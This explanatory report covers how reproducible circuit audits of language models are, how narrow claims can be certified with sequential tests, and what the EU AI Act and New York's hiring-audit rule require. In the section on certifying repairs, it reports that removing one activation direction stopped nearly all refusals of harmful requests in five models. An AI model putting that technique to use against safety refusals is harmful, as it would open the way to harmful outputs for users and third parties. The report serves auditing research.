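This test used RelP and gradients to score inputs, not to find components, so their success isn't evidence that auditors can identify the right circuit. The circuit tracer's poor result is also limited in scope, because the auditor received its output on ten fixed examples and couldn't ablate anything in the graph or choose new inputs. An auditor who could choose inputs could have changed one piece of information at a time and found which pieces were relevant without looking inside the model.

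None of these trials covers a whole circuit audit, from the first suspicion to an ablation that still works on new tests. A trial that did would need clean models as well as biased ones, and auditors who could patch and ablate components. It would also need a planted shortcut with two cues, such as first names and women's clubs, and an auditor who knew about only one of them. After the auditor repaired the model, the researchers could test it on the other cue.

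## Reporting a finding so that a second auditor can check it

A regulator can't rely on a circuit audit if a second auditor, using the same model and tools, would report something different. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this would happen on one well-studied task, in which GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

### How much the settings change the answer

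Mahale varied seven choices that an auditor has to make when looking for a circuit:

- how to score the connections
- what to replace an ablated activation with
- which altered prompts to take replacements from
- how to measure performance
- how strict a cut-off to apply when choosing the circuit's size
- how to word the prompts
- which prompts to sample.

Every option came from published work, so an auditor could defend any of them. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time because of an error in the software library. The other six gave 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit and 8,279 did not because no circuit passed the cut-off.

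A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The program classified each circuit by whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and by whether it had few, a moderate number of, or many components.

Mahale's main measure is the share of pairs of circuits that lead to different statements. Suppose ten auditors study a model, and four place a behaviour in the early layers, three in the middle and three in the late. Of the 45 pairs of auditors, 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 agree, so the disagreement rate is 33/45, or 73%.

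Mahale's 7,561 circuits also produced different statements in 73% of pairs. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in many components, mainly in early layers, and the next, from 28%, placed it in a few components, mainly in late layers. Mahale had decided beforehand that a statement could be filed only if at least 80% of circuits agreed on it. Even the simplest version of the statement, with only two possible answers, differed in 40% of pairs, out of a possible maximum of about 50%.

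Auditors would still disagree 59% of the time if they all used the same performance measure, and at least 70% of the time if they standardised any other single setting. Using the same sample of prompts would reduce disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the early-layer statement, while the late-layer statement came from circuits with few components. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections and left size out of the statement, disagreement fell to 27%. But this average includes the largest circuits, which all led to the same statement. With size still in the statement, the disagreement rate was between 34% and 58% at each size from 10 to 2,000 connections.

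The circuits contained real information about the model. Random circuits of equal size disagreed about the layers 38% of the time, compared with 27% for the circuits Mahale found. Mahale's circuits kept this advantage up to a size of 200 connections. Larger random circuits are a poor comparison because they touch nearly every component, so almost all of them lead to the same statement. Pairs of Mahale's circuits shared an average of 14% of their connections, about 45 times more than expected by chance, although the median pair shared only 4%.

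The circuits differed in behavior as well as in their connections, so they were not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Mahale ran each circuit alone, checked which prompts it got right, and found that two circuits agreed hardly more often than expected by chance.

Still, careful auditors would probably not disagree 73% of the time. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits answered correctly on only about half of the prompts. An auditor who checked faithfulness would have rejected many of them. The cut-off also rejected 78% of combinations that measured what the circuit could do alone, but under 1% of those that measured the damage from removing it, so just over half of the remaining circuits came from the second measure. The study covers only one task in one small model. Mahale has planned a repeat on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it.

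### Certifying a narrower claim

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) got more dependable results by testing narrower claims. They audited seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks: completing the sentence about Mary and John, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions.

A typical claim was that some set of at most three attention heads is enough to switch the model's answer more than 90% of the time. To test a set of heads, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from a prompt that had a different correct answer. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer.

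Each audit had four steps:

1. Search the model's heads for small sets that look promising, and estimate their success rates in a pilot.
2. Register the claim, the candidate sets and the predicted number of interventions.
3. Test the candidates on new pairs of prompts until the evidence is strong enough.
4. Check the successful set on a separate sample of at least 5,000 pairs.

The researchers kept a running score of the evidence and stopped when it reached 20, rather than fixing the number of interventions in advance. In a simplified version, the auditor tests the claim that a set succeeds more than 90% of the time, and expects a rate of 98%. Each success multiplies the score by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. Starting from 1, the score passes 20 after 36 successes in a row, and each failure raises the number of successes needed by about 19.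 If the claim is false, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can check it after every intervention without increasing that risk.

The closer the true success rate is to the threshold, the more interventions the auditor needs. For a single set of heads, the minimum number is on average

*N = ln(20) / D, where D = p · ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))*

Here *p* is the true success rate and *τ* is the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, *N* is about 58 if the true rate is 98%, but about 1,260 if it is 92%. The pilot gives an estimate of *p*, which lets an auditor predict how many interventions the test will need. The successful tests in He et al. took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and 89% of these totals fell within the range registered beforehand.

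The researchers certified 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads was enough, and every certified set passed the separate check. This success rate doesn't mean that 99% of claims about circuits are true, because they registered only claims that the pilot suggested were true and tested only those they had the resources to test.

The usual practice is to estimate success rates on a fixed batch of prompts and report any set that passes the threshold. When there are many candidate sets, one may pass by luck. He et al. compared this practice with a running score on GPT-2 models, using false claims in which even the best set fell half a percentage point short of the threshold. The usual practice accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The running score accepted none in 3,600 audits.

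The researchers also certified all 118 claims of another kind, that no smaller set of heads would be enough. These claims take more interventions to check because the auditor has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. For six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together established the exact number of heads required. Naming capitals required exactly two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but exactly three in both the smaller and the larger Qwen2.5 models tested. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate, so an auditor could not have detected this difference from their answers.

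### Why the two studies are compatible

Mahale varied the settings, but the claims made by He and colleagues specify them: the intervention, the token position, the measure of success, the threshold and the kind of prompt. The main remaining uncertainty is which prompts are in the sample, and the running score controls for that. The sample of prompts mattered least of the settings in Mahale's study, so a larger sample would not have brought the auditors closer to agreement.

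The claims also differ in what would contradict them. If two auditors each find a different set of three heads that is enough, both are right. But if one places the behaviour mainly in early layers and the other mainly in late layers, at least one description is wrong or incomplete.

A narrower claim is also less informative. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads for a task in which GPT-2 small answers with one of two names, but He and colleagues found that three heads are enough to switch the answer. An auditor who certifies only those three heads hasn't explained how the information reaches them or shown that the model has no other route.

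Auditors can certify a repair in the same way. In five models, He and colleagues needed 120 to 200 tests to certify that removing one direction from the activations would stop most refusals of harmful requests. The models refused between 65% and 91% of 572 such requests before the removal, and at most 1.4% after it. An auditor could similarly try to certify that changing the applicant's name changes fewer than 2% of an edited hiring model's decisions.

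### One finding in three wordings

The wording of a finding determines how much evidence it needs. Eshuijs and colleagues' film review classifier, which used actors' names as a shortcut, is a good example:

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Switching off these heads reduced the accuracy lost to misleading names from about 30 points to about 6." | The same result on reviews and names that played no part in the search, a comparison with random heads, and the effect on reviews without planted names |
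| "These heads carry most of the names' effect on the label." | All of the above, plus a measurement of the heads' share of the effect that stays above half under other reasonable settings |
| "The classifier uses actors' names through this circuit and no other." | All of the above, plus tests of the circuit's faithfulness and completeness, and a thorough search for other routes |

The published results support the claim about switching off the heads, at least for the classifier tested. They also make it plausible that the heads carry most of the effect, but they don't establish this. Restoring the whole circuit brought back 57% to 69% of the effect, but the circuit included the first MLP layer, so the heads' own share could be smaller. The results don't support the claim that there is no other route, because the rest of the effect remained unexplained.

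A company that only wants to know whether a repair worked can rely on the wording about switching off the heads. If it tells a regulator that it has removed the shortcut, it is making a claim about every route through the model and needs evidence for that claim.

### What the report should state

To repeat an audit of a hiring model, a second auditor would need:

- the inputs, meaning the exact version of the model, the résumés, names and prompts, and which of them the first auditor kept back for the final test
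- the intervention, including the components and token positions changed and the replacement values. "We ablated head 11.2" is too vague, because it doesn't give the replacement value
- the effect, as raw scores and interview rates for each group before and after, with the uncertainty
- the remainder, which is the gap that persists after the ablation and the part of the effect that the circuit doesn't reproduce
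- the controls, such as ablating random components of the same type and testing the model on unrelated tasks
- the settings varied, with the result for each, including any that produced no circuit.

Mahale proposes that the auditor list every option for each setting that a competent colleague could defend, give a source for each option, and publish, as code, the rule for turning a circuit into a claim. The auditor then reports what share of the combinations of settings leads to the claim. A regulator can then set a required level of agreement without deciding which settings are right.

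Testing thousands of combinations is feasible for GPT-2 small but could take too much compute for a large model. An auditor with a limited budget could start with the circuit's size and the performance measure, since these mattered most in Mahale's study. Registering the claim before the final test, as He and colleagues did, also prevents an auditor from choosing whichever wording fits the results.

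### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, usually the companies that develop them, to prepare technical documentation. These systems include many of those used for hiring, lending and medical care. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the documentation to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the system's accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable risks of discrimination. It must also include signed and dated test reports and the measures used to test for discriminatory impacts.

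The annex doesn't mention circuits or interventions on a model's components. A provider could probably meet these requirements by describing the system's design and reporting tests of its outputs. Mahale regards circuits as an obvious source of evidence about the "general logic", but the Act doesn't require that evidence.

These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, set a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments also let more companies process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity,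 where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

*Article 86*, also in the European Commission's edition, gives people affected by a decision a separate right to an explanation. A rejected applicant can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This doesn't require evidence from inside the model either. But an employer who only passes on the model's written reasoning may mislead the applicant, since that reasoning can leave out the cue that changed the decision.

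It is unclear when applicants can start to use this right. An online guide, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, lists the start date as 2 August 2026, which the amendments did not change. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying hiring systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

New York City has a narrower rule aimed at bias. Under the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. The auditor must be independent, which excludes anyone with a financial interest in the tool, according to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*.

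For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

*impact ratio = selection rate for the group / selection rate for the most selected group*

If a tool selects 30% of white applicants, the highest rate of any group, and 24% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 24/30, or 0.8. The auditor generally works from records of the employer's past use of the tool, as the National Law Review notes, so the audit doesn't require access to the model.

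This ratio can't show whether the tool reacts to names, because the groups' qualifications may differ. The ratio could be 1 despite discrimination if the Black applicants were better qualified and the tool marked them down. An auditor would need counterfactual pairs to detect this.

### What access an auditor needs

Black-box access is enough for testing counterfactual pairs. A circuit audit also requires reading and overwriting the model's activations, and attribution patching requires gradients. The auditor doesn't necessarily need a copy of the weights, because a company could host the model and offer a remote tool for these operations. The company would also have to preserve the exact model version so that a second auditor could repeat the tests.

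He et al. built an extreme example of why access to outputs may not be enough. Two tiny networks gave identical outputs at the moment of measurement, but one had feedback connections between its units and the other passed information along a chain. No number of tests limited to those inputs and outputs could distinguish them, whereas reading one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. In other examples, some facts about a network remained hidden until the researchers intervened on a unit they couldn't observe. An auditor who can only read activations chosen by the company could face the same problem.

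The AI Act gives some authorities access to a model's internals, but mostly as a last resort. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's edition, gives the national authorities that enforce the Act full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. A circuit audit also needs the trained weights, which the provision on source code doesn't mention.

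*Annex VII*, in the same European Commission edition, gives notified bodies access to trained models and their parameters, again as a last resort. Notified bodies are independent organisations that assess certain systems before they go on sale. Hiring systems don't normally need this outside assessment, so their providers assess the systems themselves.

The amended Act gives wider powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI. The Office can order companies to provide access to their systems and can appoint outside auditors. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

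A company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model would usually fall outside these powers, and may have no access to the model's activations. The Act will require the two companies to agree in writing on the technical access needed for compliance. Since compliance doesn't require evidence about circuits, that agreement might not allow an auditor to read or change activations.
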